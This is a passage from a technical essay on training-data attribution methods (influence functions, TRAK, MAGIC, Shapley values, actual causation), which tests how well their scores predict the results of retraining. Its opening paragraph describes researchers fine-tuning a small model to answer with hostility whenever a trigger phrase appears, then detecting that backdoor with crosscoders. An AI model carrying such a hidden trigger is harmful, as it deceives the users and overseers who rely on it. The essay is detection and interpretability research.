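Kowal and colleagues tried a workflow like this on a small scale. They fine-tuned a model of 33 million parameters to give hostile replies whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. They then used crosscoders, a variant of sparse autoencoders that can compare models, to find features that the fine-tuning had introduced. They chose these features without using any information about the trigger or the hostile replies. When they scored training examples against the new features, those with the trigger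 ranked near the top, with an average precision of up to 0.946, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

In this case, the researchers relied mostly on internal analysis and used attribution to link an unexplained feature to a list of documents that a person could read. But they checked the list against examples they had planted, not by retraining. The features were also new because of that fine-tuning data, so their origin was easier to find than it would be for a behaviour that develops over months of mixed training.

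Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. It emerged in the OLMo 2 models during direct preference optimisation, a stage of training that uses pairs of answers, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected. Goodfire ranked the pairs with several methods, including one based on a probe of the model's activations. For each method, it either removed the top 30,000 pairs or swapped their accepted and rejected labels, then repeated this stage of training. Swapping keeps the same prompts and answers and reverses only which answers training favours, so it removes one of the doubts about the refusal experiment, where the smaller dataset and its changed balance could have affected the result.

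## How well scores predict the result of retraining

Goodfire repeated the training, a test that could have shown its rankings to be wrong. If a harmful behaviour persists after its supposed sources are removed or their labels are reversed, it probably has other sources. Every attribution score implies a prediction that retraining could refute in this way, and all three views need the prediction to hold. On the population view, a score describes how outputs vary across retrained models, so it has to match those models. On the causal view, the claim is only this prediction. And a document is unlikely to be the origin of an attention head if the head would have formed in the same way without that document.

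An attribution score that fails to predict the counterfactual it is meant to estimate supports no causal claim, although it may still be useful for finding mislabelled images. Attribution methods estimate different counterfactuals, so each needs to be tested against its own. Researchers spent years testing influence functions against a kind of retraining that the formula, as applied to neural networks, doesn't describe.

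### What influence functions predict in a deep network

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) computed influence estimates for networks of many sizes, on data ranging from Iris, a tiny table of flower measurements, to ImageNet. The estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in very deep and wide ones. Accuracy also depended on the choice of test case and on weight decay, a penalty that keeps the parameters small. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the procedures behind such tests, starting with models that meet the convexity assumption.

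Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identified several sources of the mismatch between influence scores and retraining results. Ordinary leave-one-out retraining starts again from the original initial weights, whereas an influence function works near the finished model, so it is closer to resuming training from there. In a network with many equally good minima, the two procedures can end in different places, a difference they call the *warm-start gap*. Engineers also add a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian to make it invertible. This damping amounts to penalising movement away from the current parameters, which creates a *proximity gap*. The *non-convergence gap* arises because most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so if training resumes without an example, much of the change comes from the extra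 training and not from the missing example.

The rest is error in the ordinary sense. The method approximates a curve with a straight line (*linearisation error*), and the software solves the equations involving the inverse Hessian only approximately (*solver error*).

Bae and colleagues measured five sources of mismatch between influence-function scores and the results of retraining by deleting 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of each model. Three gaps between what the scores estimate and what retraining does accounted for most of the mismatch in every task, from regression to a small language model. For most networks, the two errors in calculating the scores were at least ten times smaller. The scores were therefore mostly calculated correctly, but they estimated something other than the result of retraining.

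They call the answer to that question the proximal Bregman response function. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped. The function returns the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j D_j(\theta,\theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,\ell(z_i;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

The Bregman divergence $D_j$ measures how far the prediction on training example $j$ has moved from the prediction at $\theta^s$. For squared error, it is the squared movement, halved if the loss is halved. The middle term favors parameters that fit example $i$ badly, and the last term is the damping.

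The model that stores a mean shows what this does. Suppose it learns in steps, starting at 0 and moving halfway to the mean of its labels each time, and stops after two steps. It goes from 0 to 2 to 3. If training resumes without the label 2 and runs until it converges, the model ends at 5, the mean of 1 and 9. That is a rise of 2, but half of it would have happened anyway, since more training on all three labels leads to 4. The proximal Bregman response, without damping, treats the model as if it had been trained on its own answers, 3, 3 and 3, and takes a 2 out of that set:

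$$\frac{3+3+3-2}{2} = 3.5.$$

The influence function, computed at 3, predicts 3.33, which is close to the response of 3.5 but far from the ordinary leave-one-out answer of 5. If training had reached 4 before it stopped, the response would also have been $(12-2)/2 = 5$.

Real networks behave much like the stopped model. Bae and colleagues trained several networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and used rank correlations to compare the influence estimates for test loss with three kinds of actual result.

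| Network | Retraining from scratch | Resuming from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With so few deletions per network, a correlation of 0.35 is hard to distinguish from zero. But nothing in the first column supports reading these scores as leave-one-out effects.

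Bae and colleagues see this as good news for influence functions, because the scores accurately estimate a different quantity, and they argue that finding mislabelled data doesn't require exact retraining effects. I think that is right about mislabelled data, but the change in meaning matters more for explanation. The score now describes what would happen if someone took the finished model and pushed it to fit an example worse while holding its other predictions roughly in place, rather than what would have happened if the example had been missing from training. This is still a claim about an intervention and can be true or false, but it concerns the finished model, and finding out where a behaviour came from requires knowing the model's training history.

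The reinterpretation has become standard. Grosse and colleagues adopted it for large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, and Barez and colleagues present it as a response to the original formulation's poor performance.

### The linear datamodeling score

To compare methods, researchers needed a test that all of them could take. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, built one from the datamodel experiments and named it the linear datamodeling score. Choose one output. Draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, each containing the same fraction of the data, and train a model on each. For every subset, add up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the examples it contains:

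$$g(S_j) = \sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i.$$

The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the outputs $v(S_j)$ of the retrained models. It equals 1 if the sums rank the subsets in the same order as the outputs do, and is near 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Researchers usually average it over many outputs, and Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough.

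Here is the whole procedure for the labels 1, 2 and 9, with subsets of two. The third column adds up the leave-one-out effects, which are −1.5, −1 and 2.5. The last column uses invented scores of 0, 0.1 and 50.

| Subset | Output after retraining | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Sum of invented scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 0.1 |
| 1, 9 | 5 | 1 | 50 |
| 2, 9 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 50.1 |

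Both sets of scores get a perfect rank correlation of 1. Yet the invented scores predict that deleting the 9 would lower the answer by 50 and that deleting the 1 would leave it unchanged, when deleting the 1 would actually raise it by 1.5. Rank correlation ignores the scale of the scores. As with datamodel weights, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result either, so the test can't check whether an example raised or lowered the output.

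Another problem is that, with a large training set, a method can score very well and still be wrong about the one document somebody cares about. If the effects of examples add up, the linear datamodeling score is close to the correlation, across training examples, between estimated and true effects. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) derives a relation of this kind. If 1,000 examples have effects of equal size, half of them positive and half negative, a method that gets 999 right and gives the last one the wrong sign scores about 0.998. A method that scores 0.96 could have the wrong sign for nearly 20 examples.

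Random subsets also differ from the removals people want to know about. A method can predict the effect of removing a random 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 but fail to predict the effect of removing every image of a plane against a blue sky.

The test is still useful because it involves actually retraining models, and a method that does badly on it should not be used to make claims about what retraining would do. But a good result does not justify a claim about a single case, because the test does not check single cases.

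### From TRAK to exact influence in a fixed run

TRAK, the method introduced with the test, treats a trained network as if it were a logistic regression. The features of each example are the gradients of the network's output on that example, randomly projected into fewer dimensions. Statisticians have long had a good one-step approximation to leave-one-out effects in logistic regression, and TRAK applies it to these features, combining results from a few trained networks. In 2023, Park and colleagues reported that, on CIFAR-10 and a language task, TRAK could match datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computation and predicted retraining far better than the influence functions they tried.

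Existing attribution methods still did not predict the results of retraining very well. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) tested TRAK and EK-FAC, the Hessian approximation that Grosse and colleagues had used. When a random 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 was removed, the existing methods' predictions had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the true losses. On a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, they did no better than guessing.

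The comparison somewhat disadvantages TRAK because Ilyas and Engstrom changed the prediction target. No function of the data can predict the differences between training runs, so they fix the initial weights and the order of the data, and predict how that particular model would have turned out if its examples had been weighted differently. They call this single-model attribution. TRAK combines several models, so differences between runs count against it.

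With the run fixed, the trained model is a definite function of the example weights, and MAGIC computes its exact derivative. Let $s_t$ be the state of training after step $t$, including the parameters, and let $w_i$ be the weight of example $i$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = \sum_t \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial w_i},$$

where the last factor is the direct effect of the weight on step $t$ alone. The algorithm works backwards from the finished model, restoring each earlier state in turn and adding up the contributions. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, had shown how to do this without storing every state.

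The small model that stopped at 3 is a good test case. In the first step, from 0, the label 2 directly raises the answer by 1/3. The second step moves the model halfway to the mean, which halves that increase to 1/6. The model's answer is already 2 when the second step starts, so the label has no further direct effect. The derivative is therefore 1/6, and MAGIC predicts that cancelling the label's part in both updates will lower the answer from 3 to 2.83. Rerunning both steps without it gives 2.78.

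The ordinary influence function predicted that removing the 2 would *raise* the answer, to 3.33. Each method is nearly right about the counterfactual it estimates. The 2 helped pull the answer up from zero during the run, but it pulls the answer down once the model has reached 3. Whether the 2 raised or lowered the answer therefore depends on which counterfactual is meant, and a developmental explanation needs the account of the run.

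MAGIC predicted the results of retraining real networks very accurately. With a random 1 per cent of the training data removed, its linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. The predicted losses also matched the true ones in absolute size, which rules out shifts that a rank correlation can't detect. For these models, this is strong evidence that the scores estimate the causal effects of training data in a particular run, and it answers the older complaint that attribution doesn't work in deep networks.

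The method needs a separate backward pass for each output, which takes three to five times as much compute as training. Its predictions also become less accurate as more data are removed, since removing 20 per cent takes the model far from the point where the derivative was calculated. The method also needs training to be smooth, so that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the derivative, and much standard training isn't. Ilyas and Engstrom's simple workaround is to start the calculation a few hundred steps into training, but then the scores leave out whatever the model learned from the data before that point. The Gemma experiment covers only fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that anyone can trace an answer to pretraining documents.

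Later work has concentrated on reducing computation. One backward pass can measure any weighted combination of outputs, so the method in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* chooses a few informative combinations and reconstructs the separate scores from them. The researchers report that it beats the other computationally practical methods on a CIFAR-10 network and a language model with 92 million parameters. Others have begun to apply MAGIC. *GUILD* (2026), for example, uses it in imitation learning to estimate how giving each recorded demonstration more weight would change performance.

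### Removing one example from one step

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, isolate the effect of a single example, which none of these random removals does. They rerun training with one example left out of one update, measure how this changes the final loss for that particular training trajectory, and check how well attribution scores rank the examples by this effect.

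Errors in predicting the result of retraining come from several sources. Some arise because the formula doesn't match the training procedure. The usual formula assumes stochastic gradient descent, where each update is the gradient times a learning rate, but most modern models use AdamW. AdamW rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients and of their squares, so a missing example continues to affect the size of later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the score that follows these dynamics. The straight-line approximation adds further error, and a small remainder comes from rounding and from graphics processors that don't give exactly the same result twice.

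The table gives rank correlations with the true effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried for three of their models.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Score that follows AdamW | Score that assumes gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
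| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the attribution method to the optimiser used in training always improves the predictions, though the largest relative gain, 500 per cent, still leaves the correlation nearly useless. The learning rate matters at least as much. Larger steps move the model further from the point where the scores' linear approximation is accurate, so a learning rate chosen to produce a good model may well be one at which the scores predict poorly.

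The earlier an example appears in training, the less reliable its score, because an error made at one step carries through all the later ones. This is a problem for the third view, since researchers who ask how an internal part first formed are often asking about early data. Deng and colleagues partly address it with a formula that estimates the size of the error for each example without retraining. On small MNIST networks, the formula's ranking agreed well with the true errors (correlations of 0.83 to 0.89), so an engineer could use it to tell which scores to distrust.

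These correlations don't contradict MAGIC's 0.97, because the models, the removals and the approximations all differ. Deng and colleagues leave an error analysis of MAGIC to future work. Their experiments test a claim about one example more directly, and their best result on a language model with a billion parameters was 0.665. That result covers only one appearance of the example. If the model reads a document in three passes through the data, removing it from one update leaves the other two appearances in training.

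### Deleting and rewriting examples in language models

Most people who fine-tune language models care more about a broad behaviour than about the loss on one sentence. They want to find the examples responsible for the behaviour, delete them and retrain. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried this with many of the standard attribution methods. They targeted behaviours that OLMo models pick up in fine-tuning, such as bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. To their surprise, filtering often had very little effect.

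If a model still shows a behaviour after being retrained without the examples that the scores identified as its source, there are at least two possible explanations. The scores may have identified the wrong examples, or the remaining data may have been enough to teach the same behaviour. For instance, a model may still learn to predict 9 without an example labelled 9 if similar examples are labelled 8 and 10. In the second case, the original model did learn the behaviour from the removed examples, even though removing them made no difference. Either way, it was wrong to claim that the model wouldn't show the behaviour without them.

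Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested a different intervention, mainly on abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence on 300 abstention queries and took 2.5 per cent of the data from each end of the ranking. They deleted these examples in some runs and doubled their weight in others, always retraining from the same base model with the data in the same order.

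Neither change worked reliably. The effects were unstable, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and were no better than the unmodified baseline. They also didn't vary consistently with the weight.

They then kept the selected questions and replaced each answer with either an abstention or a response that encourages answering. This moved the behaviour in the intended direction in all four models, by considerably more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. The largest gains were on the kinds of unanswerable question used for scoring.

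The table shows the exact figures reported for the largest model's refusal of harmful requests. They come from HarmBench, a safety test on which a higher score means a safer model. The model scored 0.841 after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Change to the examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
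| Rewrite the answers as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the answers to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

In the top row, both predictions failed. Doubling the weight of examples that should have strengthened refusal made the score slightly worse, and doubling the weight of those that should have weakened it made the score slightly better. Differences this small may be noise, in which case the ranking had no detectable effect. The bottom row shows a large effect and a clear advantage over random selection, but that advantage isn't uniform. On another test of harmful requests, rewriting random answers to discourage refusal lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.346, almost as far as rewriting the examples predicted to strengthen refusal (0.334) and further than rewriting those predicted to weaken it (0.471).

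The success of rewriting is weaker evidence about causes than it might seem. Luo and colleagues say explicitly that rewriting doesn't carry out the change an influence function describes. An influence score concerns the weight of an example as it stands, whereas a rewritten answer is a new example with a new gradient. If replacing an answer with "I can't say" makes a model abstain more, the new answer caused the change, but it doesn't follow that the old one had caused the model to abstain less.

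The experiment shows that influence scores can identify good training examples to rewrite. This seems to be partly because examples from both ends of the ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions, as measured by a direction in the model's activations. Subject matter doesn't fully explain this, because choosing examples by that direction alone worked about as well as influence scores for discouraging abstention but clearly worse for encouraging it. Luo and colleagues suggest that many of the examples chosen this way already contained abstentions, which left little to rewrite.

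Goodfire's label swaps fall between reweighting a training pair and rewriting it. A swap reverses the direction of the pair's gradient but may change its size, so it is roughly like giving the pair a negative weight. It therefore tests an influence prediction more closely than a new answer would, though the change is much larger than the infinitesimal one in the influence formula.

The failure of reweighting is harder to interpret, because either poor estimates or redundant data could explain it. Luo and colleagues computed their scores with EK-FAC, and a version of EK-FAC was among the methods that did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. An exact calculation for the same fine-tuning runs, followed by the same deletions, would help to separate the two explanations. If deleting the examples chosen by exact influence worked, the approximation would explain the failure. If it still did nothing,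 and the exact scores had correctly predicted this, then no small set of examples would be responsible for the behaviour, even if some of them ranked high.

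## Whether an average effect explains one output of one model

Even attribution scores with no estimation error can fail to explain an individual output, because training documents can substitute for one another or affect the output only in combination. This can happen with as few as two documents.

### Two documents and one answer

Suppose a language model correctly answers that a poet grew up in Lviv, and its training data include a biography of the poet and an obituary. If both documents name the poet's town, either one may be enough to teach the model the answer. If instead the biography says only that the poet grew up in the same town as a certain painter, and the obituary says the painter grew up in Lviv, the model needs both. Let the output be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a model trained on neither document scores 0.

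If either document alone is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, removing one changes nothing, so both leave-one-out effects are 0. The Shapley value averages each document's contribution over the two orders of adding them. The first document added raises the output to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each document's Shapley value is 1/2. If the output is 1 only when both documents are present, removing either one lowers it to 0, so both leave-one-out effects are 1. The second document added now contributes the whole increase, but each document comes second in one of the two orders, so the Shapley values are again 1/2.

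With ten interchangeable copies of one document, each copy has a leave-one-out effect of 0 and a Shapley value of 1/10. If the output instead required ten different documents, each would have a leave-one-out effect of 1 but the same Shapley value.

So we can't tell from a Shapley value whether the model would have lost the answer without the document. A leave-one-out effect of 0 doesn't distinguish a document that taught the model the answer from an irrelevant one. And two leave-one-out effects of 1 add up to 2, although there is only one answer to account for. A publisher negotiating a share of the revenue might accept 1/2 whether or not the model needed the document, but someone asking why the model said Lviv would want to know if it did.

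Cases like these are standard in research on *actual causation*, which asks what caused a particular event rather than what tends to cause events of that kind. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the best-known definition in 2005. Roughly, an event is an actual cause if we can change other factors so that the outcome depends on it, provided that these changes don't create a causal route from the event to the outcome that didn't operate in reality. When either document suffices, the answer would depend on the biography if the obituary were removed, so the biography is a cause. The obituary is a cause for the same reason. The soup recipe isn't a cause, because no such change makes the answer depend on it.

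This yes-or-no verdict is the same for every document that matters. Hana Chockler and Halpern had already proposed a *degree of responsibility* that varies. It equals $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other factors we must change before the outcome depends on the given factor.

| Case | Leave-one-out effect of each | Shapley value of each | Actual cause? | Responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
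| Either of two documents suffices | 0 | 1/2 | Yes | 1/2 |
| The model needs both | 1 | 1/2 | Yes | 1 |
| Any of ten copies suffices | 0 | 1/10 | Yes | 1/10 |

Responsibility matches the Shapley value when the documents are interchangeable and the leave-one-out effect when the model needs them all. (Halpern later revised the definition. Under the revision, if either document suffices, the cause is the pair and each document is only part of it. So even the specialists haven't settled what to call these cases.)

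The order of training can also determine which document teaches the model the answer. Suppose both documents name the town, but the model is trained on the obituary first and learns the answer so well that the biography then changes nothing. Without the obituary, the biography would have taught the model the same answer. Retraining on every subset gives the same results as before, so the leave-one-out effects are still 0 and the Shapley values still 1/2, even though only the obituary taught this model. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, too, only the obituary is a cause, once we include the model's state between the two documents among the factors. The case is like a standard example in which two people throw rocks at a bottle, and the second rock arrives after the first has shattered it. Scores calculated only from the outputs of retrained models can't identify which document taught the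 model, because that information is in the history of the training run.

### The run that never happened

Any claim about what a model would have done without a document compares an actual training run with one that never took place. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, describe this difficulty using potential outcomes, where $Y(1)$ is the output after training with some ingredient and $Y(0)$ is the output after training without it. The effect is $Y(1) - Y(0)$, but a single run produces only one of these outputs. In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

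Medical researchers usually average a treatment's effect over many patients. Engineers can instead retrain a model without a particular document, using the same seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. If the hardware gives repeatable results, removing the document caused any difference in the output.

However, it isn't clear what counts as the same run without one document, because training reads data in batches. Suppose six examples are read in batches of two: {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}. If an engineer deletes example 2 and lets the others move up, the batches become {1, 3}, {4, 5}, {6}, which changes all three. An ordinary shuffling program may even put the five remaining examples in an entirely different order. The engineer could instead leave the slot empty, which preserves the other batches. But training normally averages the gradients in a batch, so the engineer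 must choose whether to divide the sum of the gradients by two or by one, and dividing by one doubles the weight of example 1 in that step. Filling the slot with a new example avoids this choice but makes the result depend on the new example too.

Once the engineer has defined the removal, fixing the seed gives a definite effect for a single case, but that effect may explain very little. Suppose the model trained without the obituary answers Kraków. If training is very sensitive to small changes, deleting the soup recipe might have had the same result. The obituary did make a difference in this run, but perhaps not because of its information about the poet. To find out, the engineer would need more training runs, either deleting unrelated documents of similar length or repeating the original comparison with other seeds.

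### What a distribution over runs leaves open

In the framework of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, an example's influence is the change that its removal makes to the distribution of outputs over training runs. If $m_{\#}\mu_D$ is that distribution for dataset $D$, the influence of example $z$ is

$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\big(m_{\#}\mu_D \,\|\, m_{\#}\mu_{D\setminus z}\big),$$

where $\Delta$ can be the difference in means, the increase in variance after the removal, or the Wasserstein distance.

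The choice of influence measure also matters outside the regression task described earlier, where the most influential training points differed between mean and Wasserstein influence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also used retrained networks to rank random subsets of training data by each measure. The top tenth of subsets by mean influence and the top tenth by Wasserstein influence overlapped by 47 per cent on concrete-strength data and 54 per cent on MNIST. For mean and variance influence, the overlap was only 8 and 11 per cent, about what two unrelated rankings would give.

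Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested one set of predictions by retraining on MNIST. They used influence functions to find training examples whose removal should make an output vary less between runs without changing its average much. When they removed these examples and retrained, the variance fell. The published version of their work adds applications to choosing data for vision models and finding influential examples for image generators.

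Their experiment on leave-one-out effects is more relevant to single cases. They removed individual examples from the concrete data and compared the predicted outputs with those of retrained networks. On individual runs the correlation was close to 0, because the outputs varied far more between seeds than between removals. When they averaged predictions and results over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 90 per cent. They conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". This may account for some of the poor results of influence functions in earlier tests, but it also means that a method can predict an average effect very well and still barely help predict the outputs of the next model somebody trains.

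Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove a connection between influence functions and the distribution over runs. They fix one run and differentiate its final parameters with respect to an example's weight, as MAGIC does. If the learning rate shrinks suitably and the run settles into a local minimum, this derivative approaches the influence function at that minimum, plus a component in directions where the loss is flat, even if the loss isn't convex. Shifting each of many finished models by its own influence function therefore gives approximate samples of what training without the example would produce. The small model that stopped at 3 hadn't trained long enough for this result to apply, which is why its influence function and its derivative had opposite signs.

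The flat component depends on the history of the run, and influence functions leave it out. In the concrete experiments it barely affected the outputs, and the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90 per cent late in training. A second theorem gives a similar result for an idealised distribution of trained models, but it assumes that the example's loss is the same at every global minimum. It therefore doesn't cover a document whose absence would have led training towards a different solution, and someone explaining a single model might be looking for such a document.

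Even exact knowledge of both distributions isn't enough to establish how the obituary affects an individual run. Suppose the proportion of seeds that lead to the right answer is 50% both with the obituary and without it. The two distributions are then identical, so every measure of distributional influence is zero. But the obituary may make no difference for any seed, or it may change the answer for every seed, from wrong to right for half of them and from right to wrong for the rest.

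A large average effect does narrow the possibilities for a single model. Suppose 80 of 100 seeds lead to the right answer with the obituary and 30 do without it. Of the 80 models that were right with the obituary, at most 30 would have been right anyway. At least 10 would have been, because only 20 of the 30 seeds that succeed without the obituary can fall outside the 80. So between 50 and 70 of the 80 models needed the obituary. If we know only that a model answered correctly with the obituary, the probability that it needed the obituary is between 62.5 and 87.5 per cent. An engineer could get a definite answer by rerunning that model's seed without the obituary.

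### Following one run

Some methods follow an actual run step by step instead of comparing many runs, but they don't all measure the same thing. A learner that stores one number can illustrate the difference. Its number starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the label of each document it reads. It reads the obituary and then the biography, both labelled 1, so its answer goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75.

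| Measure | Obituary, read first | Biography, read second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the answer when the learner reads the document | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Drop in the final answer if the learner skips the document | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Data Shapley value | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The obituary moved the answer by 0.5, but skipping it lowers the final answer by only 0.25, because the biography would then have moved the answer from 0 to 0.5, making up for half of the missing 0.5.

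Trajectory-specific leave-one-out, which drops an example from one step of an actual run and keeps the other batches, measures the cost of skipping. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, avoid rerunning training by approximating the change in the final loss as

$$\eta_s\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\Big]\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s).$$

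Here $z$ is the training example, $s$ is the step at which the model trained on it, $q$ is the test case, $\eta_k$ is the learning rate, and $H_k$ is the Hessian of the batch at step $k$. The gradient on the right, times the learning rate, is the change $z$ made to the parameters. The product accounts for how later steps altered that change, and the gradient on the left converts what remains into a change in loss. For the obituary, the product is $1 - \frac12$, which reduces the parameter change from 0.5 to 0.25.

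An influence function gives two identical documents the same score wherever they appear in training, but this measure can score them differently. To study this, Wang, Song and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 410 million parameters on 1 per cent of the Pile, a large text collection. Average scores were high for a very short time at the start, low for a long period, and then rose again towards the end. Choosing good data only during the opening phase, less than 4 per cent of training, gave about half the benefit of choosing it throughout. But the method handles redundancy no better than ordinary leave-one-out. If any one of ten copies would have been enough, skipping one still makes no difference.

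In-Run Data Shapley measures something closer to the first row of the table. Wang and colleagues treat each training step as a separate game, in which the players are the examples in that step's batch. If only a subset $S$ of the batch had contributed, the change in loss on the test case would have been

$$U^{(t)}(S) = \ell\Big(q;\,\theta_t - \eta_t\sum_{z\in S}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)\Big) - \ell(q;\theta_t).$$

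The method calculates Shapley values for this game and adds up each example's values over all steps, so the examples' scores sum to the total change in loss over the run. To a first approximation, an example's score at each step is $-\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$. For GPT-2, this approximated the change in loss at a step with an error below 10 per cent, and a second-order version reduced the error to below 4 per cent. The fast calculation works only for plain stochastic gradient descent. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) addresses this limitation.

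Every game starts from $\theta_t$, the parameters that the run actually reached. The method estimates what would have happened at step $t$ without an example, then returns to the actual run before doing the same for step $t+1$. It never evaluates a model trained without the example from start to finish. Wang and colleagues aptly call their method a "contribution accountant". The second-order version reduces the scores of similar examples in the same batch, but it doesn't do this for the obituary and the biography, because the learner trains on them at different steps.

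Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, make the accounting exact. During one step, the parameters move from $\theta_s$ to $\theta_{s+1}$, and the output changes by its average gradient along the straight line between them, multiplied by the distance moved. Under AdamW, that movement is a sum of terms for individual training examples, including earlier ones that still act through momentum, plus a term for weight decay. Adding up all the steps gives

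$$f(x;\theta_N) = f(x;\theta_0) - \sum_k\sum_s \phi_s^{\mathrm{test}}(x)\,\phi_s^{\mathrm{train}}(z_k) - \sum_s \phi_s^{\mathrm{test}}(x)\,r_s.$$

Here $\phi_s^{\mathrm{test}}(x)$ is the average gradient of the output, $\phi_s^{\mathrm{train}}(z_k)$ is example $k$'s share of the movement, and $r_s$ is the share due to weight decay. Software has to estimate the average gradient from a finite number of points. With 10 points per step, the reconstruction agreed with only 74.8 per cent of a small transformer's predictions, but with 100 it agreed with all of them. For a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, Eichin and colleagues had 37 saved checkpoints and no record of every step, so they sampled a new batch of text and simulated one update at each checkpoint. The results for this model therefore describe simulated updates, not the documents it was originally trained on.

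The method decomposes the output of one training run exactly, but it did very poorly at predicting the outputs of other runs. For a network trained on CIFAR photographs, its linear datamodeling score was 0.06, against 0.05 for both TracIn and a single-model version of TRAK. Eichin and colleagues point out that this test concerns the average run, whereas their scores describe a specific one. The test was also demanding because each retrained network was trained on only half the data. On MNIST, when only a thousandth of the data was removed, their scores did better than both alternatives. Still, a decomposition can account for an output exactly and be nearly useless for predicting the effect of removing data.

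### Whether exact accounting is causal explanation

Eichin and colleagues write that their framework is "not designed to provide causal explanations". That may be too modest, because each entry in the accounts is a causal claim about a single step: this example moved the parameters in this direction, and the output changed accordingly. If the model learns the poet's town from the obituary, and training on the biography afterward changes nothing, the accounts give the obituary 1 and the biography 0. This agrees with Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation, whereas leave-one-out effects and Shapley values are the same for both documents.

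The accounts do worse when the model needs both documents. Suppose it first reads that the poet and the painter came from the same town, which isn't enough to answer the question. It then reads that the painter came from Lviv, and the output rises from 0 to 1. The accounts give all the credit to the second document and none to the first, though the model would have failed if either had been missing. Similarly, an early text that teaches a model to parse questions might get little credit for an answer that depends on that ability. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out would detect this dependence, because it follows the effect of a missing document through the later steps.

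More than one way of dividing the credit can be exact. In the table, the changes of 0.5 and 0.25 sum to the final answer, and so do the two Shapley values of 0.375. Eichin and colleagues also have to choose how to treat AdamW's rescaling of each update, because the training run doesn't determine this. Their convention, which is reasonable, is to treat the divisor, which depends on past gradients, as fixed and divide only the rest of the update among the examples. If an example made the divisor larger, and so shrank the other examples' contributions, its score leaves out that effect.

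The accounts are therefore best read as part of a developmental explanation, since they record when each document changed the output and by how much. Wang and colleagues, for instance, found that general web pages helped GPT-2 with a mathematical text only in the first few training steps, after which their contribution turned negative and then settled near zero. That sequence cannot be recovered from the final model. Showing that the output would have been different without those pages requires another training run.

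### Credit, blame and copying

Claims about credit, blame and copying usually concern a particular model and often a particular output. A musician wants to know whether *this* song drew on hers, and learning that songs like hers matter to models on average doesn't answer her question.

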